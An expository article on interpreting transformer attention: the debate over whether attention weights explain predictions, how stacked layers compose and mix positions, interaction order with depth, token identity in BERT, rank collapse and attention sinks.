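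The token–token term comes closest to a map of relations. GPT-2 splits "sapiens" into "sap" and "iens". For "iens", this term ranks "sap" first among all 50,257 vocabulary items in both head 7 and head 4, so the two heads duplicate one relation. To see how widely heads overlap, Kamoda and colleagues tested how well each head's token–token term picks out pairs that often occur side by side. Head 7 had an AUROC of 0.88, and heads 11, 6 and 0 also scored above 0.7. Even this term shows association only in the weakest sense, since it tracks which tokens tend to follow which.

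Head 1's token–token scores, by contrast, are highest between copies of the same token. Averaging the heads therefore combines the effects of word pieces, repeated tokens and closeness into one number. It can also hide cancellation. If two heads both give position j a weight of 0.6, but one adds a vector and the other subtracts the same vector, the average weight is 0.6 and their joint contribution is zero. Kobayashi and colleagues avoid this by adding the heads' weighted vectors for each pair of positions before measuring the length of the sum.

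Many newer models have no such bias vectors and use rotary encoding, which builds relative position into the score itself, so the six-term split doesn't apply to them directly. They still favor close tokens, however. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, averaged attention over all layers and found that the average weight on tokens 80 places back was 92% lower than on tokens 5 places back in GPT-2, and 90% lower in LLaMA-3.2-1B, a Meta model with rotary encoding. Some of this drop must reflect language, because nearby words are more closely related. One way to allow for the effect of distance is to compare each weight with the average weight at the same distance.

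Correlated inputs are harder to correct for. When two mutations nearly always occur together, the model can predict almost as well from either one, so training may not put the weight on the one that matters. A reader can't tell which one matters from vector lengths or effective attention.

### Is attention an explanation?

The dispute over whether attention weights explain a model's predictions began in 2019. At first it mostly concerned recurrent networks, which read a text word by word. Transformers have since largely replaced them.

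In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that if attention explains a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction. Their main model was a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions, followed by a single attention layer that combines the resulting vectors into one.

They first compared the weights with gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to a small change in each word. The rank correlation, where 1 would mean the same ordering, was about 0.37 on film reviews and around 0.1 on posts about hockey or baseball. They then shuffled the weights at random. For many texts the prediction hardly changed, even when one word had held much of the weight. Finally, they searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the prediction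 by no more than 0.01, and often found them. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative highlighted "was", but the prediction was the same. Diabetes diagnosis was an exception. When the model classified a patient as diabetic, changing the weights usually changed the prediction, probably because a few words in the record determine the diagnosis.

Jain and Wallace's most relevant result for first-layer attention comes from a simpler model. When they replaced the recurrent network with one that processes each word separately, the correlation between attention weights and gradients on film reviews rose to about 0.65. They suspected that the recurrent network had kept the correlation low, because every vector it passes to the attention layer may contain information from all the other words. Part of the rise is automatic. They held the attention weights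 fixed while computing gradients, so a word's gradient in the simpler model is its weight times another factor. But when they instead deleted one word at a time and measured the change in output, which avoids this flaw, the simpler model's correlations were still higher by about 0.375 on average.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the search for alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights for each text separately, without asking whether any trained model would produce them. A film review has 179 tokens on average, and the model reduces them to a single number, so we should expect many sets of weights to give the same result. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can be *an* explanation without being the only one.

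They proposed four tests of their own:

- **Equal weights.** They forced the model to weight all words equally. On two news tasks its F1 score, a measure of accuracy, fell by less than 0.01, so those tasks reveal little about attention. On diabetes it fell from 0.775 to 0.706.
- **Different random starts.** They retrained the model eight times to see how much the weights vary anyway. On short film-review sentences they varied little, while on patients without diabetes they varied a lot.
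- **Reused weights.** They gave the trained weights to a model that sees each word in isolation. On diabetes it scored 0.753, compared with 0.699 when it learned its own weights and 0.404 with equal weights.
- **A trained rival.** They trained a whole second model to copy the first one's predictions with different attention. On film reviews it scored 0.906, as good as the original, with clearly different weights. But the rivals' weights were usually poor guides for the isolated-word model: in a version trained to differ more strongly, they brought its score on film reviews down from 0.905 to 0.700.

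The reply showed that trained weights carry information about which words matter. It also partly confirmed the original worry, since a coherent model with different weights can predict just as well. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the answer depends on whether one wants a plausible or a faithful account of a prediction. Neither side tested whether a weight between two positions marks a dependency between two inputs, because their attention layer produced one row of weights per text rather than a weight for each pair of positions.

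*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) questioned the point of the dispute, since saliency methods already exist to measure how much each input matters to a prediction. Attention has still stayed in use as an explanation. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) uses it to show which sentences of a legal case mattered, then checks this by removing the sentences with the most attention and seeing whether the prediction changes. This is a sounder test than inspecting the weights because it changes the input.

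In 2026, Dangal and Shakya extended the question to transformers that generate text. They added a constant to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks in every head and layer. At the highest setting, attention to these tokens five places back rose by 16–24%. If attention measured importance, predictions that rely on these tokens should have improved. The change had no effect in GPT-2 or LLaMA-3.2-1B, showed some sign of harm in a larger LLaMA model, and had mixed effects in OPT-1.3B that came to about zero overall.

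Yet the tokens themselves did matter, at least in OPT-1.3B, where replacing prepositions hurt predictions more than replacing the same number of other words at 16 of the 21 distances tested. Dangal and Shakya conclude that such tokens contribute through what their vectors contain, and that the amount of attention they receive is mostly descriptive. However, they confirmed the extra attention only at short range, and the null results are for tokens 40 to 90 places back. They also changed all layers at once, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of a first-layer weight.

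## What changes when a second attention layer reads the output of the first?

Every attention layer uses the same formula. *Deep learning for pedestrians* (Boué, 2025) gives one set of equations for a head, whether its inputs are embeddings or the output of earlier layers. But the vector at position 3 holds input feature 3 and its place in the sequence when it enters the first layer, and a mixture of information from different positions when it enters the second. This affects both what information a weight passes on and why the weight is large.

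### A small example

Suppose four positions have input features x_1 to x_4. The values pass vectors on unchanged, and we leave out the residual connection for now. In layer 1, position 2 gives weight 0.3 to itself and 0.7 to position 3, so afterwards it holds 0.3 x_2 + 0.7 x_3. Position 1 gives all its weight to itself, so it still holds x_1.

In layer 2, position 1 gives weight 0.8 to position 2 and 0.2 to itself. It receives

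0.2 x_1 + 0.8 (0.3 x_2 + 0.7 x_3) = 0.2 x_1 + 0.24 x_2 + 0.56 x_3.

Feature 3 makes up more than half of the result, yet the second attention matrix has a zero in row 1, column 3. Anyone reading that matrix as a map would conclude that feature 1 depends mostly on feature 2, which supplies less than a quarter of the result.

The scores behave in the same way. Let s_12 be the score that layer 2 would give to the original features 1 and 2, and define s_11, s_13 and s_14 similarly. Suppose s_11 = 0, s_12 = 0 and s_13 = 2. Position 2 holds the mixture, so its score is 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 2 = 1.4. Position 1 has a score of 0 with itself, so the softmax gives position 2 a weight of 0.80 and position 1 a weight of 0.20, as in the example. Position 2 gets the larger weight entirely because of feature 3. (Position 3 gets almost no weight if layer 1 has filled it with x_4 and s_14 is far below zero.)

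### One entry, many pairs

To write this in general, let y_i be the vector at position i after layer 1, and let B_ia be the amount of input feature a in it:

y_i = Σ_a B_ia x_a.

Without a residual connection, B is just the first attention matrix. With W′ for the second layer's query–key matrix, the score becomes

s′_ij = y_iᵀW′y_j = Σ_a Σ_b B_ia B_jb x_aᵀW′x_b.

Each second-layer score is a sum over pairs of input features, so with ten positions, one score can combine a hundred pairs. The second layer also mixes the values. If A′ is the second attention matrix, the amount of feature a that reaches position i is Σ_j A′_ij B_ja, the sum over all routes from a to i through intermediate positions j.

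*Fundamental limits of learning in sequence multi-index models and deep attention networks* (Troiani, Cui and colleagues, 2025) extends this to any number of layers, for a model with one head per layer and no separate value matrices. After every layer, the vectors are the original inputs multiplied by a mixing matrix, and the next layer's scores contain that matrix twice, once on the query side and once on the key side. The table x_aᵀW′x_b sits between the two copies, and each of its entries depends on only one pair of inputs, as in a first layer. If the mixing matrix B did no mixing, the second layer would be as readable as the first.

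In the example, multiplying the two attention matrices recovers the 0.56 because the values pass vectors on unchanged. It does not explain why position 2 received its large weight.

B also depends on the input. The score of 1.4 is 0.7 × s_13, and the factor 0.7 came from a softmax that involved features 2 and 3. Suppose we replace feature 2 with another feature that keeps s_12 at 0 but makes position 2 split its first-layer weight evenly. The score drops from 1.4 to 1, even though feature 1's scores with the other two features are unchanged. Features 1, 2 and 3 therefore interact within one second-layer score, which a first-layer score cannot express. Ustaomeroglu and Qu's guarantee covers a single layer, and they list stacked layers among the topics for later work.

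### Query, key and value composition

Real heads also transform what they move. If M is the first head's value matrix followed by its output matrix, and the residual connection is back in place, then

y_i = x_i + Σ_a A_ia M x_a,

where A is the first attention matrix. Putting this into the second-layer score gives four parts:

| Part of the score | Query side | Key side |
|---|---|---|
| x_iᵀW′x_j | input feature i | input feature j |
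| Σ_a A_ia (Mx_a)ᵀW′x_j | content that layer 1 moved to i | input feature j |
| Σ_b A_jb x_iᵀW′Mx_b | input feature i | content that layer 1 moved to j |
| Σ_a Σ_b A_ia A_jb (Mx_a)ᵀW′Mx_b | content that layer 1 moved to i | content that layer 1 moved to j |

Only the first part fits the reading of attention as a map of dependencies. Elhage and colleagues call it Q-composition when a first-layer head changes a later head's queries, and K-composition when it changes the later head's keys. The last row contains both kinds of composition.

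In V-composition, the second head moves content that the first head had already moved, so the pair acts as one "virtual" head with attention matrix A′A. The original translation encoder, with six layers of eight heads, has 48 ordinary heads and 960 possible virtual heads made from two of them. Virtual heads are still simple to handle in a model without feed-forward networks. Recording the attention matrices and holding them fixed makes the output a linear function of the input tokens, and V-composition is then only matrix multiplication. Q- and K-composition can't be simplified this way because they change the attention matrices themselves.

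Two heads in successive layers need not compose. A head typically works with between a tenth and a hundredth of the dimensions of the vectors it receives, so a later head can easily ignore what an earlier one wrote. Elhage and colleagues measured composition by multiplying the two heads' weight matrices and comparing the size of the product with the sizes of the separate matrices. In a two-layer language model without feed-forward networks, they found strong K-composition with one first-layer head, which attends mainly to the previous token. A software bug had hidden some of the other composition, and the corrected figure, published in 2023, shows that two second-layer heads also draw on a head that attends to the last several tokens. Removing the virtual heads had little effect on this model's loss, though Elhage and colleagues suspect that virtual heads matter more in larger models.

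K-composition produces induction heads. Suppose a text contains the tokens A B and, much later, another A. In layer 1, the position of B receives a copy of A, the token before it. In layer 2, the query from the later A matches that copy, so the later A attends to B and the model predicts that B will come next. The attention score comes from matching A with A, even though the attention map appears to show a link between A and B.

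Induction heads work even on random tokens repeated three times, where no association learned from ordinary text could help. Their attention maps are still useful because they often show which token the model predicts will recur. Elhage and colleagues point out that gradients can also miss the copied A. When a head puts almost all its attention on B, a small change in the key hardly alters the attention weight, so a gradient-based measure assigns little importance to the copy.

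Nichani and colleagues could see the separate parts of the score directly because, in the form of the transformer they trained, each head's output goes into new coordinates instead of being added to the old ones. Ordinary transformers of this type can be rewritten in the same form, but the vectors become longer. In the trained model, the only large block of second-layer query–key weights compared the original symbol at one position with the parent's symbol that layer 1 had copied to another. This is pure K-composition, and the block had converged to an identity matrix, which gives a high score exactly when two symbols are equal. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) reports the same split between layers, in which only the first puts appreciable weight on the previous state and the second combines the resulting pairs across the sequence.

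### Residual connections, normalisation and feed-forward networks

A residual connection makes the second matrix easier to read, but only in part. In the example, position 1 now holds x_1 + x_1, or 2 x_1, and position 2 holds x_2 + 0.3 x_2 + 0.7 x_3, or 1.3 x_2 + 0.7 x_3. Feature 2 is the larger part of what position 2 sends, as the map would suggest. But the score is 2 × (1.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 2) = 2.8, which comes entirely from feature 3, so position 1 attends to position 2 because of feature 3 and then receives mostly feature 2.

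The contribution of feature 2 could also shrink again. Elhage and colleagues describe the residual path as a running sum in which information persists unless a later layer removes it, and they found hints that some heads and neurons do remove it. We would have to measure a trained model to know how much of its own feature a position keeps.

Layer normalisation in the second layer scales each position by a factor that depends on the whole mixture there. If x_2 and x_3 have length 1 and are at right angles, 1.3 x_2 + 0.7 x_3 has length 1.48; if they point the same way, it has length 2. Replacing feature 3 can therefore change how much feature 2 contributes after normalisation, even when the first-layer weights stay the same.

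Feed-forward networks do more damage to the formula, because they are nonlinear. Suppose the network squares its input, and treat x_2 and x_3 as single numbers. Then

(0.3 x_2 + 0.7 x_3)² = 0.09 x_2² + 0.42 x_2x_3 + 0.49 x_3².

The middle term belongs to both features, so they no longer have separate shares. The sum over pairs is exact only when there is nothing nonlinear between the two attention layers. This is a serious restriction, since feed-forward networks hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and Elhage and colleagues left these networks out of most of their analysis.

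### Interaction order and depth

Such products let a model express interactions among more than two features. *Higher-Order Token Interactions via Quantum Attention* (2026) defines interaction order precisely for inputs that are each +1 or −1. Any function of such inputs can be written in exactly one way as a sum of products, and its order is the number of inputs in the product with the most inputs. An attention score multiplies one query by one key, so a single layer naturally works at order two.

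Elhage and colleagues found that in one-layer language models, a head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The head's score connects "keep" with "in", and its value connects "keep" with "mind", but no part of the head depends on all three words together.

A single attention layer can sometimes make up for the lack of a second by being larger. *Beyond Pairwise Attention* (2026) cites a theorem about Match3, the task of finding three numbers in a list that add up to a multiple of some fixed number. A single ordinary attention layer needs resources that grow with the length of the list, while an attention unit that scores three positions at a time can solve the task with a constant embedding dimension.

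Adding layers is the more common solution. Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, stacked the factored attention layers that can reproduce a Potts model exactly, and squared the output of each layer before passing it on. A skip connection, another name for a residual connection, also carries the original input to the second layer. The prediction for a hidden site i is then a softmax over

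h_i = Σ_j A′_ij V′ [ s_j + (Σ_k A_jk V s_k)² ],

where s_j is the symbol at site j and the square applies to each component separately. The s_j term gives pairwise interactions between i and j. The square multiplies the symbols at two sites, k and l, and so produces interactions among three sites, with strength

J_ikl = Σ_j A′_ij A_jk A_jl.

A similar product of the value matrices sets how the symbols combine. Site j is only where the information from k and l meets. If A′_12 = 0.8 and A_23 = A_24 = 0.5, then sites 3 and 4 jointly affect site 1 with strength 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2. The second matrix has no entry linking site 1 to site 3 or 4. Its large entry for site 2 also sets the strength of an ordinary pairwise link between sites 1 and 2, so we can't tell the two effects apart from this matrix alone.

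Each squaring doubles the largest number of symbols in a product. A model with n layers squares n − 1 times, and the hidden site adds one more symbol, so the model can reach at most order 2^(n−1) + 1. This limit is 2 for one layer, 3 for two, 5 for three and 33 for six. A model that reaches order 5 can't necessarily represent every interaction of that order. The formula depends on squaring; softmax and the usual feed-forward networks have no such simple limit.

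### The four-body experiment

Rende and colleagues used artificial data, in which symbols interact in groups of four, to test the effect of depth. They drew 25,600 sequences of 20 symbols from a vocabulary of 10, then trained models with one, two and three factored layers to fill in hidden symbols. For comparison, they computed the lowest loss possible with the true interactions and trained models limited to two-way or three-way interactions.

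The one-layer model matched the best two-way approximation, the two-layer model matched the best three-way approximation, and the three-layer model recovered the full four-way structure. An appendix gives the maximum order for n layers as n + 1 instead of 2^(n−1) + 1. The experiment fits both formulas, since each requires three layers for order four, but the derivation supports 2^(n−1) + 1.

The three-layer model learned in stages. Its loss levelled off first at the level of the best two-way approximation, then at that of the best three-way one, before reaching the minimum. Rende and colleagues tracked how far each layer's weights had moved from their starting values. The last layer moved first, during the two-way stage. The middle layer moved during the three-way stage, and the first layer changed only near the end.

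### When the last layer holds the pairwise map

In this model, the pairwise dependencies were in the last layer, although one might expect them in the first layer and more complex ones above it. When Rende and colleagues trained on data with only pairwise interactions, the first layer's weights vanished during training, and the whole map was in the last layer.

They explain this with a simplified two-layer model in which each input is a single number and the task is to predict one input from the others. If all attention weights start at zero, the gradient for the first layer is also zero, because its output can affect the prediction only through the second layer, whose weights are still zero. The second layer receives the original inputs through the skip connection, so it can start learning immediately.

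For Gaussian data, which have only pairwise dependencies, any first-layer weights can only raise the expected loss or leave it unchanged. With even a tiny penalty on large weights, training has one stable end point, at which the first layer is zero and the second layer's weights are

C⁻¹h.

Here h lists the covariances between the hidden variable and the others, and C holds the covariances among those others. The weights the formula gives are the coefficients of an ordinary linear regression. When the model predicts Z in the earlier gene chain, X → Y → Z, the formula gives Y a weight of 0.8 and X a weight of exactly 0. A second-layer matrix can therefore correctly map direct dependence.

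The second layer is readable here because the first has stopped mixing anything, which is consistent with the two-layer score formula. Once the data contain three-way correlations, a first layer with zero weights is generally no longer stable, and training can push its weights away from zero.

Much of the result follows from the design of the model. The first layer's output is always squared, so an unsquared input can reach the prediction only through the skip connection and the last layer. In an ordinary transformer, a first-layer head can also add its output directly to the final sum, and either layer could store a pairwise relation. The task also matters. In the hidden-graph task of Nichani and colleagues, the first layer has to find each position's parent because the second layer needs the symbol copied from that parent. So although a first-layer score always concerns two input features,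 the important pairwise dependencies may be in another layer.

### Order of learning in language models

Rende and colleagues also looked for stages of learning in real text. They trained factored models with two, four and six layers on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and used them to generate copies of the data with interactions limited to orders 3, 9 and 33. They then trained an ordinary four-layer BERT-style model on the original stories and tested it on the copies during training.

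After 30,000 steps, the loss had largely stopped improving on the copies limited to orders 3 and 9, but it was still falling at 100,000 steps on the order-33 copy. A two-layer GPT-style model showed the same pattern, with low-order copies levelling off within 500 steps. The copies are imperfect because the sampling method may leave traces of the original text. The experiment also tracks when a model learns an interaction but does not locate it in a layer.

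Evidence about layers in ordinary language models is more limited. *How Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (2026) compared the attention weights of Pythia-1.4B, an open language model, with patterns predicted from the leading terms of the training gradient. Layer 2 came to resemble those patterns later than layers 13 and 24. This is loosely similar to the late start of the first layer in the four-body experiment, although the patterns are not interaction orders. Troiani and colleagues proved that the layers of their own two-layer model need different amounts of data before they can be learned better than by chance, so those layers are also learned in sequence.

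### Does interaction order rise with depth in ESM-2?

Two studies from 2026 examined interaction order at each layer of a 30-layer version of ESM-2, a protein language model. They used measurements of GB1, a small protein domain in which experimenters had varied the amino acids at four sites and recorded how well each variant worked.

Rahimimovassagh, Garibay and colleagues (2026), in *ORBIT-FMIB*, arranged the variants into groups of 16. Each group contains every combination of the original amino acid and one alternative at each of the four sites. A Walsh transform splits the measurements in a group into an average and 15 components: four for single sites, six for pairs, four for triples and one for all four sites together. With only two sites, the pair component would be

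(f_00 − f_01 − f_10 + f_11) / 4,

where f_01 is the measurement with only the second site changed. It is zero if the effects of the two mutations simply add up. The researchers applied the same transform to ESM-2's internal vectors after each layer, then trained small neural networks to estimate how strongly each vector component depended on the matching measured component.

The researchers left open whether ESM-2 loses higher-order information with depth. In their first analysis, the third- and fourth-order signals seemed to peak around layers 11 and 14 and then fade, while the lower orders stayed near their maximum up to the last layer. There, the fourth-order signal was at 81% of its peak, compared with 96% for single sites. When the researchers repeated the whole analysis, the gap between higher and lower orders shrank from 0.107 to 0.017, and its sign depended on how they paired the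 test data.

A simpler method gives a clearer picture. Rahimimovassagh, Karwowski and Yousefi (2026), in *When Can You Trust Neural Critics?*, used ridge regression, a form of linear regression that gives the same answer every time on the same data. They measured the share of variance it explained in groups it had not been fitted to:

| Interaction order | Embeddings | Average over layers 1–30 |
|---|---|---|
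| 1 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.82 |

The zeros in the embedding column are unavoidable because each site's embedding depends only on its own amino acid, so it contains no interactions between sites. After the first layer, the scores stay nearly flat. A recheck of all 15 components at layers 1, 15 and 30 gave scores between 0.78 and 0.99, so even the fourth-order component was available after a single layer. Two other protein models, ESM-1v and ProtT5, showed the same jump and plateau.

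In ESM-2, one full layer, with its softmax and feed-forward network, is enough to produce vectors in which all four sites interact. Interaction order therefore does not increase layer by layer, the way it can in the factored model with squaring. Attention maps become harder to interpret from the second layer on, because that layer takes those vectors as input.

The scores probably overstate how well the regression would do on new proteins, or even on new mutations, because the groups used for fitting and testing share amino acids and sometimes whole sequences. The lower scores for higher orders may also be partly due to noisier measurements. A regression can find information in a vector that the model never uses, so the results do not show which interactions ESM-2 uses to compute its attention scores or predictions.

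## How much do positions mix in trained transformers?

The algebra of a second layer allows any amount of mixing, so only measurements on trained models can show how much takes place.

Brunner and colleagues made two such measurements on BERT. They first tried to identify the input token at a position from the vector there, then estimated how much that token still contributed to the vector. The two results seem at first to contradict each other.

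### Recovering a token from its position

They ran 408 examples (21,723 tokens) from a paraphrase dataset through the model and recorded the vector at every position after each of the 12 layers. For each vector, they looked up the nearest input embedding in the same example. They counted the token as identified if this was the embedding that had entered at that position. An example had 58 tokens on average, so random guessing would be right about 1.7% of the time.

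Plain lookup worked well up to layer 4, and then its success rate fell steadily. Next they trained a linear map for each layer to convert the vectors back towards the input embeddings before the lookup. With these maps and cosine similarity, which compares the directions of vectors but not their lengths, the lookup identified 93% of tokens even at the last layer.

Most tokens therefore remain identifiable, but the way BERT stores their identity changes with depth. A map trained on layer 1 identified fewer than 70% of tokens at layers 11 and 12. A map trained on layer 12 identified 94% at that layer and generally did better on earlier layers.

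One weakness of the test is that the input embeddings include the position vectors, so a map could succeed partly by recovering the position instead of the word. Brunner and colleagues doubt that this explains the result, because other researchers had found that BERT discards much of its positional information after layer 3.

### How much of a vector comes from its own token

The second method, Hidden Token Attribution, uses gradients. Let e_j be the vector at position j after some layer, and x_i the input embedding at position i. The share of input i in e_j is

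‖∂e_j/∂x_i‖ / Σ_k ‖∂e_j/∂x_k‖,

which measures how strongly e_j responds to a small change in input i, as a fraction of its total response to all inputs.

| After layer | Median share of a position's own token | Positions where another token has a larger share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
| 12 | 10.7% | 30% |

After a single layer, the token's own share is already below a third. After the last layer it is 10.7%, which is still about six times what an equal split among 58 tokens would give. Nearby tokens supply much of the rest, although distant ones contribute more in later layers than in early ones. Nouns, verbs and adjectives keep a larger share than prepositions and determiners. Two other datasets gave similar results.

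Like other gradient-based measures, these shares can miss an input that determined where a head attends, as happens with induction heads.

A token can supply a tenth of a vector and still be identifiable if the other tokens' contributions lie in separate directions. At the last layer, another token contributes more than the original one at 30% of positions, but the linear map fails to recover the original at only 7%. So at least 23% of tokens are outweighed by another token and can still be recovered. Suppose position 2 holds 0.3 x_2 + 0.7 Mx_3, where M moves x_3 into coordinates that the original embeddings don't use. A linear map that drops those coordinates and rescales the others gives back x_2 exactly. Brunner and colleagues leave open how BERT keeps identity and context apart, so this is only one possible explanation.

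So in a deep attention map, labelling position 2 with its original word is not wrong, since the vector there usually still represents that word. But the label doesn't show which part of the vector attracted the attention weight.

Some designers see the dilution of token identity as a flaw. *TIDE* (2026) proposes an architecture that supplies each token's identity at every layer, whereas a standard transformer supplies it only once. This could make the token easier to identify at each layer, but the vectors would still contain context.

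### Maps that look right after shuffling

Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Explain't*, hoped to use attention to study how language models represent abstraction, such as the relation between "Labradoodle" and "dog". They dropped the idea after testing its assumptions. By the middle layers, the cosine similarity between a token's vector and its original embedding had fallen substantially. *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* (2025) similarly reports that from about layer 8, the embeddings nearest to a vector are no longer useful for interpreting it.

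Abdelhalim and colleagues describe the fall in similarity to the embedding as a loss of token identity. The BERT results suggest a weaker conclusion, that the vector has changed a lot but the token may still be recoverable from it. In BERT, plain lookup also got worse with depth, but a linear map still recovered most tokens.

In their other test, they shuffled the token embeddings, swapped positions or added noise to the attention scores, and the maps still looked linguistically structured. If a map looks just as sensible after such changes, then looking sensible is poor evidence that the model has found a relation between the words. One likely cause is that some heads, such as GPT-2's head 7, favour nearby tokens whatever they are.

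However, the attention part of the paper gives no numbers for the fall in similarity and no measure of how structured a map looks, so it is weaker evidence than the layer-by-layer results for BERT.

### Why repeated averaging makes positions alike

Mixing can also make the vectors more similar to one another. Apart from the transformation by the value matrix, attention replaces each vector with a weighted average. Suppose positions 1 and 2 hold the numbers 0 and 1. Position 1 gives them weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and position 2 gives them weights of 0.4 and 0.6. After one layer, the positions hold 0.3 and 0.6. If the weights stay the same in later layers, the difference between the positions shrinks from 1 to 0.3, then 0.09, then 0.027.

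The attention weights in a transformer change from layer to layer, which makes the mixing worse. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) showed in *Attention is Not All You Need* that similar vectors produce similar keys, so the weights depend less and less on which position is attending. The next layer then averages even more uniformly. The result is called rank collapse because a matrix with identical rows has rank one.

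To measure collapse, they subtract from every position the one vector that best fits them all, and call what remains the residual. They prove that a layer of pure attention, without residual connections or feed-forward networks, leaves a residual no larger than a constant times the cube of the residual before it. If that constant is 1, a residual of 0.5 falls to at most 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two, and 10⁻⁸ after three. The bound guarantees collapse only when the weights or the initial differences between positions are small enough, but in experiments collapse was more widespread.

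Residual connections do the most to keep the vectors from becoming alike, because they provide a path through every layer that involves no averaging. When Dong and colleagues removed these connections from BERT and the related models ALBERT and XLNet, the vectors quickly became alike. Feed-forward networks can also slow this collapse in theory, but they did not visibly do so in this test, perhaps because removing the residual connections gave them inputs unlike those they were trained on.

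Dong and colleagues also checked how many attention layers information needs to pass through. They trained small transformers to memorise labels, sort letters and find the outline of a set of points, then kept only the routes of a given length. A route of length one goes through a single head and skips all the other layers. Routes of this length alone gave accuracies above 0.8, 0.6 and 0.65 on the three tasks, while long routes did little better than guessing.

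The models had only six layers and two or three heads per layer, so the result may not hold for large models. If it does, most useful content in large models moves between positions only a few times. That would limit how mixed the values are, but it would not make the deep attention matrices readable, because even a head on a short path computes its weights from vectors that contain everything earlier layers added.

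### Attention sinks as a brake on mixing

In large language models, many heads place most of their weight on the first position, which often holds a marker for the beginning of the text. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that this pattern, called an attention sink, protects a model from over-mixing, the tendency of deep models to blend positions too much on long inputs.

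They prove an upper limit on how strongly the final vector at position j responds to a small change in input i. The limit adds up all routes from i to j through the layers. Each route contributes the product of the attention weights along it, with an extra term wherever the residual connection lets the route stay at the same position. More layers and longer inputs create more routes.

A sink makes these products smaller. Suppose a route changes position in three layers, with a weight of 0.3 each time, so its product is 0.027. If a sink at the first position takes 80% of the attention and the other weights shrink in proportion, each 0.3 becomes 0.06 and the product falls to about 0.0002. The first position adds little if its value vector is short. However, the limit treats the attention weights as fixed, so it leaves out any effect that changing input i has on them.

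Barbero and colleagues changed one word of a prompt for Gemma 7B, for example from "greatest" to "best", and tracked how far the change spread. It spread much more when they left out the marker at the beginning of the prompt, and the attention weights were also less concentrated. Part of this difference may be damage from removing a token the model relies on. In their own small models, leaving out a marker that had always come first in training raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

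The argument predicts stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. Barbero and colleagues tested the first prediction on three Llama 3.1 models and counted the heads that give the first position an average weight of at least 0.8:

| Model | Layers | Heads in total | Heads with a strong sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 1,024 | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 5,120 | 73% |
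| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 16,128 | 78% |

The models differ in width as well as depth, so depth may not be the only cause. The test of text length is cleaner because it varied only the length of the training sequences, using models of about 120 million parameters trained on 5 billion tokens each. Sinks were almost absent at 128 tokens and much stronger at longer lengths.

One head in Gemma's first layer attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe. Otherwise it attends to the first position, a sink whose value vector is the shortest. The large weight there means only that the head is inactive, as attention to the separator often does in BERT.

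Models can work without sinks if they have another way to switch a head off. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) added a gate that can scale down a head's output, and the sinks disappeared in models of 1 billion and 15 billion parameters. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), the most effective gate reduced attention to the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%. On inputs of 128,000 tokens, longer than those in training, the gated model scored 58.8 on a standard test, compared with 31.7 for the model without the gate.

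*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) found that fixed gates left the sinks in place, so the gate must respond to the current vector to remove them. These results support the idea that sinks act as an off switch, but count against Barbero and colleagues' stronger claim that sinks are necessary for learning from long texts. Some sinks may not be off switches, however. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) cites work that distinguishes sinks that let a head do nothing from sinks that broadcast information to other positions.

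Sinks take up much of the attention map in deep layers. In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) gave the model inputs of 40 tokens and measured attention from the second half of each. In layers 4 to 11, an average of 56% of the weight went to the first position. When they deleted the content of the token there, the figure stayed at 56%. When they replaced the position vector of position 1 with that of position 2, it fell to 2%. So more than half of the weight in these layers depended on a token's position rather than its content. Other architectures produce sinks by other mechanisms.

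### Mix, compress and refine

If sinks slow mixing, the amount of mixing in a layer should depend on how many of its heads have one. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, followed this through the layers of text-generating models with 410 million to 120 billion parameters. They propose three phases:

- **Mix**, in roughly the first 20% of the layers. Heads spread their attention widely, and positions collect context.
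- **Compress**, from about 20% to 85% of the depth. Many heads attend to the first position, and little new mixing takes place.
- **Refine**, in the last 15%. Heads attend sharply to a few positions, often the current token or the one before it.

Their mixing score is the average entropy of the rows of an attention matrix. It is high when each position spreads its weight evenly and zero when each position attends to only one position. Across several models, the score fell abruptly from 0.7–0.75 to 0.3–0.4 after the first few layers. In some models, the mixing phase lasted just one layer.

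*Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) gives an example of early mixing. When the input is split into single characters, attention in the early layers combines information from the characters of a word, and the vectors come to encode which word they spell. When a later layer attends to the position of one letter, it may therefore be using information about the whole word.

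Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues attribute the end of the mixing phase to massive activations, a few extremely large components in the vector at the first position that make the vector 1,000 to 10,000 times longer than before. When they removed what the first layer's feed-forward network adds to this vector in Llama 3 8B, the vector stayed close in length to the others, and the share of heads with a sink fell from its usual 85–100% to zero. But *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* describes a model that had sinks without massive activations, so these activations can't be the only cause of sinks.

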